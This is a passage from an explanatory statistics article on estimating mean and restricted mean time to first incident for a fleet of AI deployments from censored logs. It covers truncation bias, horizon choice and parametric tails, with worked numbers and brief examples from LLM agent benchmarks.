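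Many people have estimated the mean anyway, sometimes without realizing it. *Mean Survival Time from Right Censored Data* (Zhong and Hess, 2009) reports that several statistical programs compute the mean by changing the last observation to a death if it was censored. An operator who uses such a program to calculate the fleet's mean would get 11.4 months, and might well report that figure to the insurer.

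The convention lowers the mean only slightly when the curve is already low. In Kaplan and Meier's example of eight items, the longest-lived is lost from view at 12.1 months, with the curve at 0.26. Setting the curve to zero there gives a mean of 7.18 months. If someone had followed that item until it failed at 14.3 months, the estimate would have been 7.76 months. The fleet's curve stops at 0.889, so the same convention leaves far more out of the fleet's mean.

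A curve that reaches zero can also be untrustworthy. Suppose one of the 418 systems had stayed under observation for an extra month and had an incident at month 13. It would have been the only system at risk, so the Kaplan-Meier curve would have dropped from 0.889 to zero, and that one incident would have made the estimated mean 12.3 months. In *Tobit regression for modeling mean survival time*, Gong and Schaubel (2018) call such final drops unstable and hard to believe.

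### How much of the mean is missing

Let L be the time of the last observation. The full mean is the area under the true curve on both sides of L:

mean = ∫ S(t) dt from 0 to L + ∫ S(t) dt from L to infinity.

Setting the curve to zero at L removes the second term. That missing area is the *truncation bias*, and it always makes the mean too low. It equals S(L) × m, where m is the average *further* time to an incident among systems that reach L without one. This is because, in the first worked example, only a share S(L) of the horizontal bars extends past L, and those bars extend past it by m on average.

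For the fleet this gives

mean = 11.4 + 0.889 × m.

The log is equally consistent with the surviving systems running for another year on average and with their running for another five years. The full mean is 22 months in the first case and 65 months in the second.

A constant hazard is the simplest assumption that settles the matter. Under it, a system that has run for a year without an incident is no more or less likely to have one next month than a new system is. Then S(t) = exp(−ht), the mean is 1/h, and the missing area is

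∫ exp(−ht) dt from L to infinity = exp(−hL)/h = S(L) × mean.

So the share of the mean that lies beyond the last observation is S(L), the height at which the curve stops. For the fleet, that share is 89%. The full mean would be a little over 100 months, and the 11.4 months in the table would be about a ninth of it.

If the hazard rises with age, the survivors have less time left on average than a new system, and the missing share is smaller than S(L). If it falls with age, perhaps because the most fragile deployments fail first, the survivors have more time left and the missing share is larger than 89%. In either case, an operator can roughly estimate the missing share from the last height of the curve.

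### Simulations of the drop-to-zero mean

Zhong and Hess tested the drop-to-zero mean on simulated data, for which they knew the right answer. They drew lifetimes from exponential, normal, uniform, log-normal, gamma, log-logistic and Weibull distributions. They drew censoring times uniformly between zero and an upper limit U, and adjusted U to set the proportion of censored lifetimes, which ranged from 0% to 90%.

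The bias grew with censoring, and it grew fastest for the three distributions with long right tails (the log-logistic, the log-normal and the exponential). The others showed little bias until about 60% of the lifetimes were censored, and the normal distribution showed little even at 90%. Zhong and Hess concluded that the bias may already be too high at 30% censoring, since analysts seldom know which distribution their data follow.

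Their paper shows the individual biases only in graphs, but we can calculate the missing share of the mean from their design for the exponential distribution, which has a constant hazard. In a very large sample, the last observation falls close to U, so the missing share is S(U). At 30% censoring, U is about 3.2 times the mean and 4% of the mean is missing. At 60%, U is 1.13 times the mean and 32% is missing. At 90%, U is about a fifth of the mean and 81% is missing.

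When lifetimes are normally distributed, nine in ten can be censored without any harm to the estimated mean, which looks surprising next to that last figure. Suppose lifetimes have a mean of 10 months and a standard deviation of half a month. To censor 90% of them, U has to be about 11.1 months. Most systems leave observation before they fail, but a few stay for the full 11.1 months, by which time about 99% of systems would have failed. The survival curve therefore falls almost to zero, and the area under it is nearly complete.

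The proportion of censored systems is therefore a poor guide to truncation bias. The fleet has 92% of its systems censored, but its truncation bias is large because the curve stopped at 0.889. The bias would be small if the curve had reached 0.01. A report that gives only the number of censored systems omits the more useful figure, which is the survival probability where the curve stops.

Zhong and Hess also found that the variance of the estimated mean was generally much smaller than the bias and did not increase with censoring. A margin of error based on that variance therefore doesn't show how biased the estimate is. For the fleet, the formula in *Kaplan–Meier Estimator* gives a 95% interval of 11.3 to 11.5 months for the area under the survival curve up to month 12. Anyone who reads this as an interval for the full mean will think the mean is known to within a few days.

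Statistical corrections for bias may not help. The *jackknife* leaves out one observation at a time and estimates bias from the changes in the result. Khan and Shaw (2013), in *Robust Bias Estimation for Kaplan–Meier Survival Estimator with Jackknifing*, show that the jackknife estimate of bias in the Kaplan-Meier mean is zero unless the longest observation ended in a failure and the second longest was censored. In their simulations with 100 exponential lifetimes and a true mean of 1, the estimated bias was −0.07 with 10% censoring and −0.43 with 80%. It shrank to −0.34 with 90% censoring, even though heavier censoring hides more of the curve. The fleet's longest observations are all censored, so the jackknife estimate would be zero. Khan and Shaw avoid this problem by replacing the longest observation with a guess at its true value, which requires an assumption about the tail.

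Zhong and Hess recommend reporting the median instead, the time by which half the systems have failed. Its average bias in their simulations was only 0.0001, but they could test it only up to 60% censoring because the median is undefined if the curve never falls to 50%. The median works well for many medical studies. *Kaplan–Meier Estimator* describes a trial in which 88 of 138 patients with liver cirrhosis died, and the median survival was 4.27 years. The fleet's curve is still far above 50%, so its operator cannot report a median.

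### More systems or longer follow-up

A larger fleet doesn't correct the drop-to-zero mean, just as it didn't correct the two shortcuts. With 10,000 systems, the interval around the 11.4 months would shrink from about ±0.13 to ±0.04, but the curve would still stop at 0.889. *The Strong Law under Random Censorship* (Stute and Wang, 1993) proved that averages computed from a Kaplan-Meier curve converge to a fixed value as the sample grows. When no system can be observed for more than 12 months, that value is the area under the survival curve up to month 12.

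Longer follow-up reduces the bias because it moves L to the right. With a constant hazard at the fleet's average rate, the missing share falls from 89% after one year to 79% after two, 56% after five and 31% after ten. It takes about 25 years, or three times the mean, to fall to 5%. Few operators will run the same kind of system for that long, and an insurer needs an estimate sooner.

The general condition, stated by Ding and Nan (2013) in *Estimating mean survival time*, is that the range of possible censoring times must contain the range of possible survival times. If a system could have its first incident at month 200, there must be some chance that observation lasts until then. Under this condition, an estimate of the mean can come as close to the truth as we like, given enough systems. Ding and Nan add that studies easily violate the condition because follow-up usually has a fixed end.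 The fleet's log violates it too, because it closes at month 12. Voinot and colleagues set a much weaker condition for the restricted mean, requiring only that some systems have a chance of staying under observation up to the chosen horizon.

Meeting the condition may not help much in practice. A fleet with no closing date meets it if incidents and departures both happen at constant rates, because observation can in principle last for any length of time. But if 90% of systems leave before an incident, on average 48% of the mean lies beyond the longest observation in a fleet of 1,000 systems, and 24% in a fleet of a million.

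Gill's conditions are stricter because he also wanted the ordinary margin of error to be valid. As the sample grows, the missing area has to shrink faster than the random error. This requires the chance of still being under observation to fall more slowly over time than the chance of still being free of incidents. With constant rates, this means fewer than half of the systems can be censored. A fleet in which nine in ten systems have had no incident is far from meeting that condition.

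Ding and Nan found a way to estimate the full mean despite short follow-up. They use a regression in which the incident time, or a known transformation of it such as the logarithm, equals a constant plus the effect of a system's characteristics plus a random error with the same distribution for every system. If a characteristic matters and varies widely enough, some systems will have such short expected times that even the late incidents among them happen before follow-up ends. The regression can then estimate the whole error distribution from those systems and apply it to the rest. In theory, the characteristic has to range without limit, in which case the length of follow-up no longer matters.

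They tested this on simulated samples of 100 and 400, with follow-up so short that 76% to 88% of the times were censored. The bias in the estimated constant was minimal when the main characteristic followed a normal distribution, which has no limits, and very small when it was spread evenly from −2 to 2. The bias became noticeable when the range was only −0.5 to 0.

For AI deployments, the natural characteristic to use would be traffic. A log with some deployments busy enough to have an incident within weeks, along with many quiet ones, could in principle support an estimate of the mean for all of them. But these simulations were designed so that the regression had the right form. An operator would have to assume that the effect of traffic follows the same formula in quiet deployments as in busy ones, and most of the incidents that could show otherwise would happen after the log closed.

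## Reporting a restricted mean over a fixed period

The fleet's operator cannot estimate the full mean without making assumptions about the months after the log closed, but can report the restricted mean over 12 months, which is 11.4 months.

In symbols, with E standing for the average over all systems,

restricted mean = E[min(T, τ)] = ∫ S(t) dt, from t = 0 to τ.

The earlier calculation measured the area under the fleet's curve. Averaging the smaller of T and 12, with Efron's weights for the systems, gives the same figure:

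(40 × 3 + 24 × 6 + 46.8 × 10 + 889.2 × 12) / 1,000 = 11.40 months.

Nobody has to guess when the 889 that reach month 12 would have failed, because each of them counts as 12.

The restricted mean also depends on when incidents happen, unlike the survival probability at month 12. If all of the fleet's weighted incidents had come at month 3, or all at month 10, S(12) would still be 0.889, but the restricted mean would be 11.0 months in the first case and 11.8 months in the second.

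### The margin of error

The usual variance formula, as Nemes, Gustavsson and Jauhiainen (2022) give it in *Focused Information Criterion for Restricted Mean Survival Times*, is

variance = the sum of A² × d / (r(r − d)) over all incident times up to τ,

where A is the area under the curve between that incident time and τ.

| Month | A | d / (r(r − d)) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.402 | 0.0000417 | 0.00294 |
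| 6 | 5.522 | 0.0000337 | 0.00103 |
| 10 | 1.778 | 0.0001196 | 0.00038 |

The contributions add up to 0.00435, so the standard error is the square root of that, 0.066 months, or two days. The 95% interval runs from 11.27 to 11.53 months. *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Klinglmüller, Fellinger and colleagues, 2025) uses r² in place of r(r − d), which gives a standard error of 0.065 months.

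Month 3 accounts for 68% of this variance, whereas month 10 accounted for most of the variance of S(12). An error in the drop at month 3 shifts the curve for the next nine months, while an error at month 10 shifts it for only two.

For the same reason, the operator lost very little precision when systems left early. *Restricted mean survival time* (Royston and Parmar, 2013) gives a formula for the standard deviation of min(T, τ), which is 1.98 months for the fleet. If all 1,000 systems had stayed under observation until an incident or month 12, the standard error would have been 1.98/√1,000, or 0.063 months. Half the fleet left before then, but the standard error rose only to 0.066 months, because most of the uncertainty comes from month 3, when every system was still under observation.

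Shared flaws increase the uncertainty more. With the 20 model versions and the correlation of 0.1 used earlier, the standard error grows to about 0.16 months and the interval widens to 11.1–11.7 months.

### Bias inside the horizon and beyond it

A restricted mean with τ inside the follow-up period has no truncation bias, because it isn't meant to include the area beyond the last observation. The Kaplan-Meier curve can still have a very small bias. Nemes and colleagues cite a bound from Gill, which says that the curve's average error at any time t is no larger than the chance of an incident by t multiplied by the chance that no system is still at risk at t. This bound is practically zero for the fleet at month 12, which 418 systems reached. Nemes and colleagues warn that the bias can matter if no systems, or almost none, are at risk at τ.

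Choosing a horizon within the data does not correct other faults in the log, such as informative censoring. Suppose again that 30 of the withdrawals at month 8 came just before an incident. The restricted mean would then be 11.25 months, just outside the 95% interval.

Reporting the 11.4 months as the "mean time to incident" brings back the whole truncation bias, since the mean under a constant hazard is a little over 100 months. *Beyond Fixed Restriction Time* (Sun, Schaubel and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025) mentions earlier advice to set the horizon at the longest follow-up time so that the restricted mean approximates the full one. That is reasonable only if the survival curve has almost reached zero by then, and the fleet's has not. It is probably safest to include the horizon every time the figure is reported, as in "11.4 of the first 12 months".

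### Why time lost is easier to read

When few systems fail before the horizon τ, restricted means are all just below τ. With a constant hazard, the restricted mean is M × (1 − exp(−τ/M)), where M is the full mean. *Time lost* is τ minus the restricted mean, which equals the area above the survival curve up to τ.

| Full mean (months) | Restricted mean over 12 months | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 10.69 | 1.31 |
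| 102 | 11.32 | 0.68 |
| 204 | 11.65 | 0.35 |
| 408 | 11.83 | 0.17 |
| No incidents ever | 12.00 | 0 |

Doubling the full mean from 102 to 204 months raises the restricted mean from 11.32 to only 11.65 months, a difference of ten days, or 3%. This difference is about five times the fleet's standard error, so 1,000 systems are enough to detect it. But a manager who sees the two restricted means side by side may think the fleets are equally safe.

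Cancer trials show the same compression. Royston and Parmar compare ASTEC, a trial in endometrial cancer, with OE02, a trial in oesophageal cancer. The hazard ratios (the hazard in one group divided by the hazard in the other) were 1.16 and 0.85, so the effects were about equally strong in opposite directions. But over five years, the two groups' restricted means differed by about one month in ASTEC and three and a half months in OE02, because far more of the ASTEC patients survived. *Assessment of proportional hazard assumption in aggregate data*, a review of clinical trials, also found that hazard ratios showed systematically larger effects than ratios of restricted means.

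Royston and Parmar don't regard this as a defect, because they argue that a hazard ratio can look impressive when patients gain hardly any time. They also argue that the one-month difference in ASTEC was arguably of little practical importance. A manager who is planning only the coming year could say the same about the ten days. An insurer who expects to renew the policy for many years has more reason to care that one fleet has half the hazard of the other.

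Time lost keeps the absolute scale and makes the difference visible. In the table it roughly halves each time the full mean doubles. The fleet's time lost is

0.04 × 9 + 0.024 × 6 + 0.0468 × 2 = 0.60 months,

or 18 days per system, and the 4% of systems that failed at month 3 account for 0.36 of it. The standard error is still 0.066 months, but that is 11% of the time lost and only 0.6% of the restricted mean, so readers are less likely to overrate the precision. The 30 doubtful withdrawals, which seemed to make little difference when they moved the restricted mean from 11.40 to 11.25, raise the time lost by a quarter.

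The word "lost" comes from medicine, where the event is often death. An AI system usually keeps running after an incident, so the 18 days are the average part of the first year that falls after a system's first incident, not downtime.

### Choosing the horizon

| Horizon (months) | Systems at risk | Restricted mean | Time lost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 760 | 5.88 | 0.12 | 0.019 |
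| 9 | 440 | 8.69 | 0.31 | 0.040 |
| 12 | 418 | 11.40 | 0.60 | 0.066 |

The fleet loses 2% of a six-month period and 5% of a twelve-month one. An operator who wants to look safe will be tempted to report the six-month figure, so the horizon should be fixed before anyone sees the survival curve. Royston and Parmar raise a similar concern about trials, where a researcher could pick the horizon that gives the "most significant" result.

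The horizon should depend on what the estimate will be used for. *Comparative effectiveness research with average hazard for censored time-to-event outcomes* gives the example of CANVAS, a trial that used a six-month horizon because outcomes over six months were of primary interest. An insurer who sells cover by the year would want a 12-month horizon. Even a restricted mean needs an assumed tail if its horizon is past the last observation.

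Enough systems must also remain at risk at τ in every group that the operator wants to report separately. *Strong Simultaneous Inference for Restricted Mean Survival Time Processes in Multi-Arm Trials* (2026) simulated trials that split each treatment group into smaller strata. With a horizon of 15 months, at least one of these strata had a curve that stopped too early in about 12% of the trials. The share rose to 34% at 18 months and 75% at 24. An operator who splits 1,000 deployments by model version, customer type and permissions could easily have the same problem.

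Restricted means are comparable between groups only when they use the same horizon. If version 1 has been live for a year and version 2 for six months, the restricted mean of version 2 cannot exceed six months, however safe it is, so both versions need a horizon of six months or less. Comparisons of time lost also need a shared horizon. When incidents are rare and come at a constant rate, doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the time lost, because about twice as many systems fail and the average time between a failure and the horizon also doubles.

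If the operator only wants to know whether two versions differ, a weighted form of the log-rank test, a standard comparison of survival curves, may be more sensitive than a test based on restricted means. Klinglmüller and colleagues simulated trials in which the hazard ratio changed over time, and in most of them the weighted log-rank tests were more likely to detect a real difference.

### Letting the data choose

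If no horizon was fixed in advance, a rule can set one from the data. In *Bayesian analysis of restricted mean survival time adjusted for covariates using pseudo-observations*, Orsini, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried several rules on a prostate cancer trial that they had first analyzed with a five-year horizon. One rule takes the 90th percentile of the observed times. Another takes the latest time at which the standard error of the survival curve is still below a limit of 5% or 7.5%. A third takes the shorter of the two groups' longest observed times. The horizons ranged from 4.60 to 6.66 years, and the conclusions were generally consistent, though the later horizons gave wider intervals.

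All of these rules give 12 months for the fleet. More than 40% of its systems were observed for the full 12 months, and the standard error of S(12) is only 1.2%. Royston and Parmar would stop at the last incident, month 10, because they estimate the restricted mean from a smooth fitted curve and want to avoid extrapolating it. That caution seems unnecessary for a Kaplan-Meier curve with 418 systems under observation until month 12. *On the empirical choice of the time window for restricted mean survival* (Tian, Jin and colleagues, 2020) proved that the horizon can extend to the longest follow-up time, even if that observation is censored, under a fairly mild condition on the censoring.

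If the horizon depends on the log, a second log from an identical fleet might give a horizon of 11.6 months instead of 12, and the two restricted means would estimate different quantities. Tian and colleagues show how to compute a valid margin of error in this case, but Klinglmüller and colleagues prefer a horizon fixed in advance for trials meant to settle a question. *On Sample Size Determination for Augmented Tests Based on Restricted Mean Survival* also favors a fixed horizon for such trials, and leaves open how to choose the sample size when the horizon will depend on the data.

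Sun and colleagues search more aggressively, looking for the horizon at which the difference between two groups is largest relative to its standard error. They then account for that search in the margin of error. If the researcher fixes a list of candidate horizons beforehand, the search does not reduce precision in large samples. They applied the method to a trial of 866 patients with pancreatic cancer, in which the treated group did better for the first 18 months, and found a clear benefit that the log-rank test had missed. An operator could use the method to detect a difference between two model versions, but the horizon it selects may not be useful to an insurer.

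### Restricted means for language-model agents

No agent dropped out before the fixed end of Bogdanov and colleagues' marshmallow experiment, a multi-turn consistency study from September 2026. The restricted mean is therefore the average number of steps before an agent took the early reward or reached the end.

The paper reports a horizon of 20 steps, a restricted mean of 16.47 steps, and a share of 82.45% of runs in which the agent never took the early reward. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because those runs alone would contribute 0.8245 × 20 = 16.49 steps to the mean, which is already more than 16.47. The steps are numbered 0 to 19, so the area under the survival curve probably covers 19 steps. If so, the time lost is about 2.5 steps instead of 3.5, which is a large difference for a one-step error in the horizon.

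The restricted mean of 16.47 steps is an average over eight models, all released by 2025, and 64 experimental conditions. At each step, the odds of taking the early reward were 8.65 times as high for agents told to act as a child as for agents told to act as an adult. When the experimenters removed the personas, including instructions to crave or like sweets, almost every agent waited to the end. The restricted mean therefore depends heavily on the experimenters' mix of conditions, and it would be different for a deployment with a different mix.

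The restricted mean also doesn't show when the failures happened. GPT-4o-mini had a low hazard almost throughout, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly in the first few steps. Llama 3.1 8B had one burst of failures early and another from step 14. A run that fails 18 steps before the horizon lowers the restricted mean as much as nine runs that each fail two steps before it, so the survival curve needs to appear next to the restricted mean, as it does in the study.

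Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, ran the same kind of test on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone. In 19,200 runs with a stated horizon of 19 steps, the restricted mean was about 14.8 steps, so the mean time lost was about 4.2 steps, and 75.9% of agents never took the early reward. They computed margins of error by resampling whole trials instead of single agents. They also report a median of 14.8 steps, but the median is undefined because the survival curve ends at 76% and never falls to 50%.

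*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) defines a counterpart of time lost for jailbreaks, called Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery. It adds up the chance of having found a jailbreak by each try in a budget of 10, so it is larger when discovery comes sooner.

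## Adding a parametric tail

The restricted mean covers only the fleet's first 12 months, but the insurer asked about the full mean. To estimate it, the operator has to extend the survival curve past month 12, and most of the estimate then depends on incidents that haven't happened yet.

The estimate is the sum of two areas:

full mean = observed area + assumed area.

Up to the last observation, at time L, the curve is the Kaplan-Meier or Breslow estimate. After L it is a *parametric* tail, a formula with a fixed shape and one or two numbers that the analyst estimates from the data. *Clinicians' Interpretation and Preferences for Survival Data Visualisation* (2025) uses the same kind of sum for patients and warns that choosing the formula is subjective.

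For the fleet, the assumed area is 0.889 × m, where m is again the survivors' average further time to an incident. Each method of fitting a tail sets the value of m. A tail of the wrong shape causes *extrapolation bias*, which, unlike truncation bias, can make the mean too high as well as too low.

### An exponential tail from the end of the curve

The simplest tail assumes a constant hazard. Statisticians call it the Brown-Hollander-Korwar completion, a name that also appears in the R code for *kaplan meier imputation*. It uses the only exponential curve that starts at 1 and passes through the last point of the estimated curve:

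S(t) = exp(t × log S(L) / L) for t > L.

The hazard of this curve is −log S(L) / L, and because it is constant, m is 1 divided by the hazard.

At month 12 the fleet's curve is at 0.8892, and −log 0.8892 = 0.1174. The hazard is 0.1174/12, or 0.98% a month, and m is 102.2 months. The full mean is then

11.40 + 0.8892 × 102.2 = 102.3 months.

Lotspeich and Garcia (2022), in *Escaping the Trap*, use the same formula but start the tail at the last incident. For the fleet that is month 10. The same drop now takes ten months instead of twelve, so the hazard rises to 1.17% a month and m falls to 85.2 months. The observed area is also smaller, because it stops at month 10:

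9.62 + 0.8892 × 85.2 = 85.3 months.

The two answers differ by 17 months because one joins the tail at the last incident, in month 10, and the other at the last observation, in month 12. Joining at month 10 discards 836 system-months of observation without an incident, and the resulting curve falls to 0.869 by month 12, where the Kaplan-Meier estimate is 0.889. Month 12 seems the better choice for this fleet. In a log with frequent incidents, the last incident and the last observation are close together, so the choice hardly matters.

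Statistical software makes this kind of tail easy to add. Stata's *stci* command, which summarises survival times, has an option that extends the curve exponentially from the last observed time and reports an "extended mean". The manual calls the result "an ad hoc approximation that can at times be misleading" and recommends plotting the extended curve. In the manual's example of 40 subjects, the tail raises the mean by only about 1%, from 231.4 to 234.3, whereas the fleet's tail multiplies its mean by nine.

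### A rate from the later data

An exponential tail tied to the last point of the survival curve uses the average hazard over the whole follow-up. If the most fragile systems failed early, that average is too high for the systems that remain, and the operator may prefer a rate estimated from the later months.

Grama, Tricot and Petiot, in *Long Term Survival Probabilities and Kaplan-Meier Estimator*, keep the Kaplan-Meier curve up to a threshold and attach an exponential tail there. They estimate its mean as

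m = exposure after the threshold / incidents after the threshold.

Suppose the operator sets the threshold at month 6. After that month's incidents, 741 systems were still under observation. The 301 that left at month 8 contributed two months each, the 22 with an incident at month 10 contributed four, and the 418 that reached month 12 contributed six. That makes 3,198 system-months with 22 incidents, so m = 3,198/22 = 145.4 months. If the operator keeps the observed curve up to month 12 and uses this rate afterwards, the full mean is

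11.40 + 0.8892 × 145.4 = 140.7 months.

Starting the tail at month 6 itself, as Grama and colleagues would, gives 142 months.

| Exponential tail | Hazard per month | Observed area | Assumed area | Full mean | Share from the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined at the last incident (month 10) | 1.17% | 9.6 | 75.7 | 85 months | 89% |
| Joined at the last observation (month 12) | 0.98% | 11.4 | 90.9 | 102 months | 89% |
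| Rate from months 6 to 12 | 0.69% | 11.4 | 129.3 | 141 months | 92% |

All three tails have the same shape and come from the same log, yet the largest mean is 65% higher than the smallest. About nine-tenths of each mean comes from the area under the tail. The operator takes both the tail's starting height and its hazard from the log, but that hazard is for the first year, and the operator has to assume it stays the same for the next ten or twenty.

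The third tail is also sensitive to the choice of threshold.

| Rate taken from | Incidents | System-months | m | Full mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After month 3 | 41 | 5,678 | 138 | 135 months |
| After month 6 | 22 | 3,198 | 145 | 141 months |
| After month 8 | 22 | 1,716 | 78 | 81 months |
| After month 10 | 0 | 836 | Infinite | Infinite |

Moving the threshold from month 6 to month 8 leaves the same 22 incidents but removes nearly half of the exposure, so the mean drops from 141 months to 81. There are no incidents after month 10, and the method keeps the curve at 0.889 forever. The mean changes this sharply because the fleet's incidents fall on only three dates. With incidents spread over many dates the changes would be smoother, but the operator would still have to choose between an early threshold, which includes months that may not resemble the future, and a late one, which leaves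 too few incidents to estimate a rate.

Grama and colleagues automate the choice of threshold. Their procedure starts with the longest observed times and moves the threshold earlier until a test rejects a constant hazard after it, then selects a threshold from the range searched. They tried the procedure on samples of 20 and 500 lifetimes simulated from a gamma distribution, with about 77% of the lifetimes censored. Its estimates of the survival probability at late times had much smaller errors than those from the Kaplan-Meier curve.

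That result supports exponential tails less strongly than it seems to. The Kaplan-Meier curve stays flat after the last incident, so almost any sensible downward-sloping tail would be more accurate. The simulations used a gamma distribution to violate the assumption of a constant hazard, but the gamma hazard levels off with age, so an exponential tail is nearly correct at high ages. The simulations also measured errors in survival probabilities, not in the mean.

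Their medical example shows that a tail can reverse a comparison. In a trial for a liver disease, the Kaplan-Meier curves put survival at 13 years at 36.0% in the control group and 31.9% in the treated group. With exponential tails, the estimates were 27.4% and 31.5%, which put the treated group ahead. An operator who compares two model versions by their full means could see the same kind of reversal.

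Komukai, Hattori and Rachet (2023), in *On a fundamental problem in the analysis of cancer registry data*, get a late hazard from the curve itself. Under a constant hazard, −log S(t) rises in a straight line, so they fit a line to several points near the end of follow-up:

−log S(t) = a + b × t,

where the slope b is the hazard. They continue the curve as exp(−a − bt). If the operator uses the fleet's curve at months 6, 8, 10 and 12, the slope is 0.0103 and the full mean is 98 months. Without the month 6 point it is 80 months. The line doesn't have to pass through the last point, so the curve can jump slightly where the tail begins, in the first case from 0.889 to 0.885.

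### A Weibull tail

A Weibull tail allows the hazard to rise or fall with age:

S(t) = exp(−ρ × t^ν).

The hazard is constant if ν is 1, which makes the tail exponential; it rises with age if ν is above 1 and falls if ν is below 1. The usual way to fit this tail is constrained maximum likelihood, which comes from Moeschberger and Klein's comparison of methods for heavily censored data, *A Comparison of Several Methods of Estimating the Survival Function* (1985).

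The constraint is that the tail must meet the observed curve at L. This requires ρ = −log S(L) / L^ν, so once the analyst has chosen ν, ρ follows. Maximum likelihood then selects the ν under which the logged data would have been most probable. In practice, a computer searches for the ν that maximises

sum of log h(t) over the systems with an incident − sum of ρ × t^ν over all systems,

where t is each system's logged time and h(t) = ρ × ν × t^(ν − 1) is the Weibull hazard.

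When the fleet's tail is joined at month 12, its ν is about 1.42 and the full mean is about 50 months, half of what the exponential tail gives from the same point. This estimate isn't very reliable, since all 81 incidents fall on three dates, the first at month 3. The fit finds a rising hazard because it treats the first three months as free of incidents. But the fleet's incident rate fell from 1.08 per 100 system-months in the first half of the year to 0.69 in the second, which suggests a falling hazard. The log is too coarse to show whether the hazard is rising or falling.

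Analysts can choose from many other formulas. Wolfram's *Estimate Expected Survival with Incomplete Data* takes 11 lifetimes, five censored, and offers exponential, Weibull, log-normal and Gompertz-Makeham tails for the same curve. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) instead draws a straight line from the start of the curve through its last point and down to zero. For the fleet, the line reaches zero at 108 months and the mean is 54 months. The line is easy to draw, but it implies that no system could run for more than nine years without an incident.

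*Clinicians' Interpretation and Preferences for Survival Data Visualisation* describes a tail with more theoretical support. Extreme value theory shows that many distributions have tails of a similar form beyond a high enough threshold, which gives the analyst a reason to prefer one family of formulas. But normally only a small fraction of cases lies beyond such a threshold. In the fleet, 89% of systems lie beyond month 12, so the theory gives little support for any particular tail there.

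### One model for the whole curve

An analyst can also replace the step-shaped curve entirely and fit one formula to all the data. For an exponential distribution, the maximum likelihood estimate of the mean is the total exposure divided by the number of incidents:

8,678 / 81 = 107 months.

The shortcut that gave 8.7 months divided the same exposure by all 1,000 systems. Dividing by the 81 incidents gives the right answer if the hazard is constant.

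The exponential, Weibull, Gompertz, log-normal and log-logistic distributions are the most common choices for a whole-curve fit, according to *The use of registry data to extrapolate overall survival results* (2019). Fitting one formula to the whole curve is simple to explain and uses every incident. But the early months usually contain most of the incidents, so they can determine the shape of the tail despite having little to do with it. Attaching a parametric tail to the Kaplan-Meier curve keeps this error out of the observed part. For the fleet, though, the observed part makes up only a tenth of the mean, so this helps little.

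A *spline*, a smooth curve made of pieces that meet at points called knots, can describe the hazard more flexibly. *survextrap* (2023), an R package for extrapolating survival, gives an example that fits two models to five years of data from a trial's control group and extends both to 20 years. The models describe the first five years in the same way, but one has its last knot at the final event, after which the hazard is constant, while the other has its last knot at 20 years, so the hazard can keep changing.

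The first model's extrapolation has a fairly narrow interval, and the second's has a very wide one. Neither model used any data from years 5 to 20, so the first interval is narrower entirely because that model assumes a constant hazard. That assumption is the package's default if the user doesn't choose a last knot. The wide interval probably reflects the real uncertainty better, although its exact width depends on where the user puts the knots.

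### The margin of error with a tail

An operator who reports a full mean will want a margin of error. Gong and Fang (2012), in *Asymptotic properties of mean survival estimate based on the Kaplan–Meier curve*, derived a variance formula for the area under a Kaplan-Meier curve with an extrapolated tail. In their simulations, the estimated mean was unbiased and the confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Gong and Schaubel, in *Tobit regression for modeling mean survival time*, add that the method works with any parametric function fitted to the curve. They criticise it because combining two separate techniques can be hard to justify and because the existing version can't estimate the effects of a system's characteristics.

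Such margins are wide for the fleet. The 95% interval for S(12) runs from 0.865 to 0.914. If the operator uses each end to fit an exponential tail joined at month 12, the full mean runs from about 83 to 133 months, whereas the interval for the restricted mean was only about eight days wide. A small error in S(12) becomes a large error in the full mean because the tail projects it over many years.

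The rate from months 6 to 12 is estimated from only 22 incidents, so the mean time based on it has an interval of about 97 to 208 months from chance alone. Flaws shared between systems would widen both intervals.

Neither interval includes the 50-month estimate from the Weibull tail. These intervals account for chance in the number of incidents but not for uncertainty about the shape of the tail.

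### Lotspeich and Garcia's simulations

Lotspeich and Garcia compared estimates with and without a tail on simulated data. They were studying Huntington's disease, a genetic disorder whose symptoms worsen around the time of diagnosis. They wanted to use the time to diagnosis to predict how severe a person's symptoms would be, but most people in their study had not been diagnosed when observation ended.

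Their method fills in each missing time with its expected value. For someone censored at time W, the filled-in time is

W + (area under S(t) beyond W) / S(W).

The second term is the average further time for a system that reaches W, so it has the same truncation problem as the mean. For example, a customer withdrew system B at month 8. If the fleet's curve stops at month 12, system B's filled-in time is 11.9 months. With the exponential tail joined at month 12, it is 109 months. Earlier methods measured the area under the curve only up to the longest observed time, while Lotspeich and Garcia extended a Breslow curve and integrated to infinity.

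They considered four ways to extend the curve past the last event: the conventions of holding it at its last value or dropping it to zero, and an exponential or a Weibull tail. They excluded the first from the simulations because it makes the area under the curve infinite. The Weibull tail gave the least bias and the most precise estimates, so they used it in the main comparison.

In the main simulations each person belonged to one of two equally likely groups, Z = 0 or Z = 1. The time to diagnosis, X, followed a Weibull distribution with a falling hazard (shape 0.75) and a scale twice as large in the second group. The outcome was

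Y = 1 + 0.5 × X + 0.25 × Z + random noise.

Lotspeich and Garcia drew censoring times from exponential distributions, with rates that censored about 17%, 49% or 82% of the values of X. Samples had 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 people, and they simulated each combination 1,000 times. After filling in the censored times, they ran the regression and compared the estimated coefficient on X with the true value of 0.5.

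With 17% censoring, adding a parametric tail reduced the largest error in the coefficient from 20% to about 4%. The results were less clear with heavier censoring.

| Censored | People | Bias without a tail | Bias with a Weibull tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 100 | +25% | +18% |
| 49% | 500 | +8% | +12% |
| 49% | 1,000 | +0.1% | +8% |
| 49% | 2,000 | −6% | +4% |
| 82% | 100 | +200% | −44% |
| 82% | 500 | +157% | −5% |
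| 82% | 1,000 | +138% | +15% |
| 82% | 2,000 | +117% | +23% |

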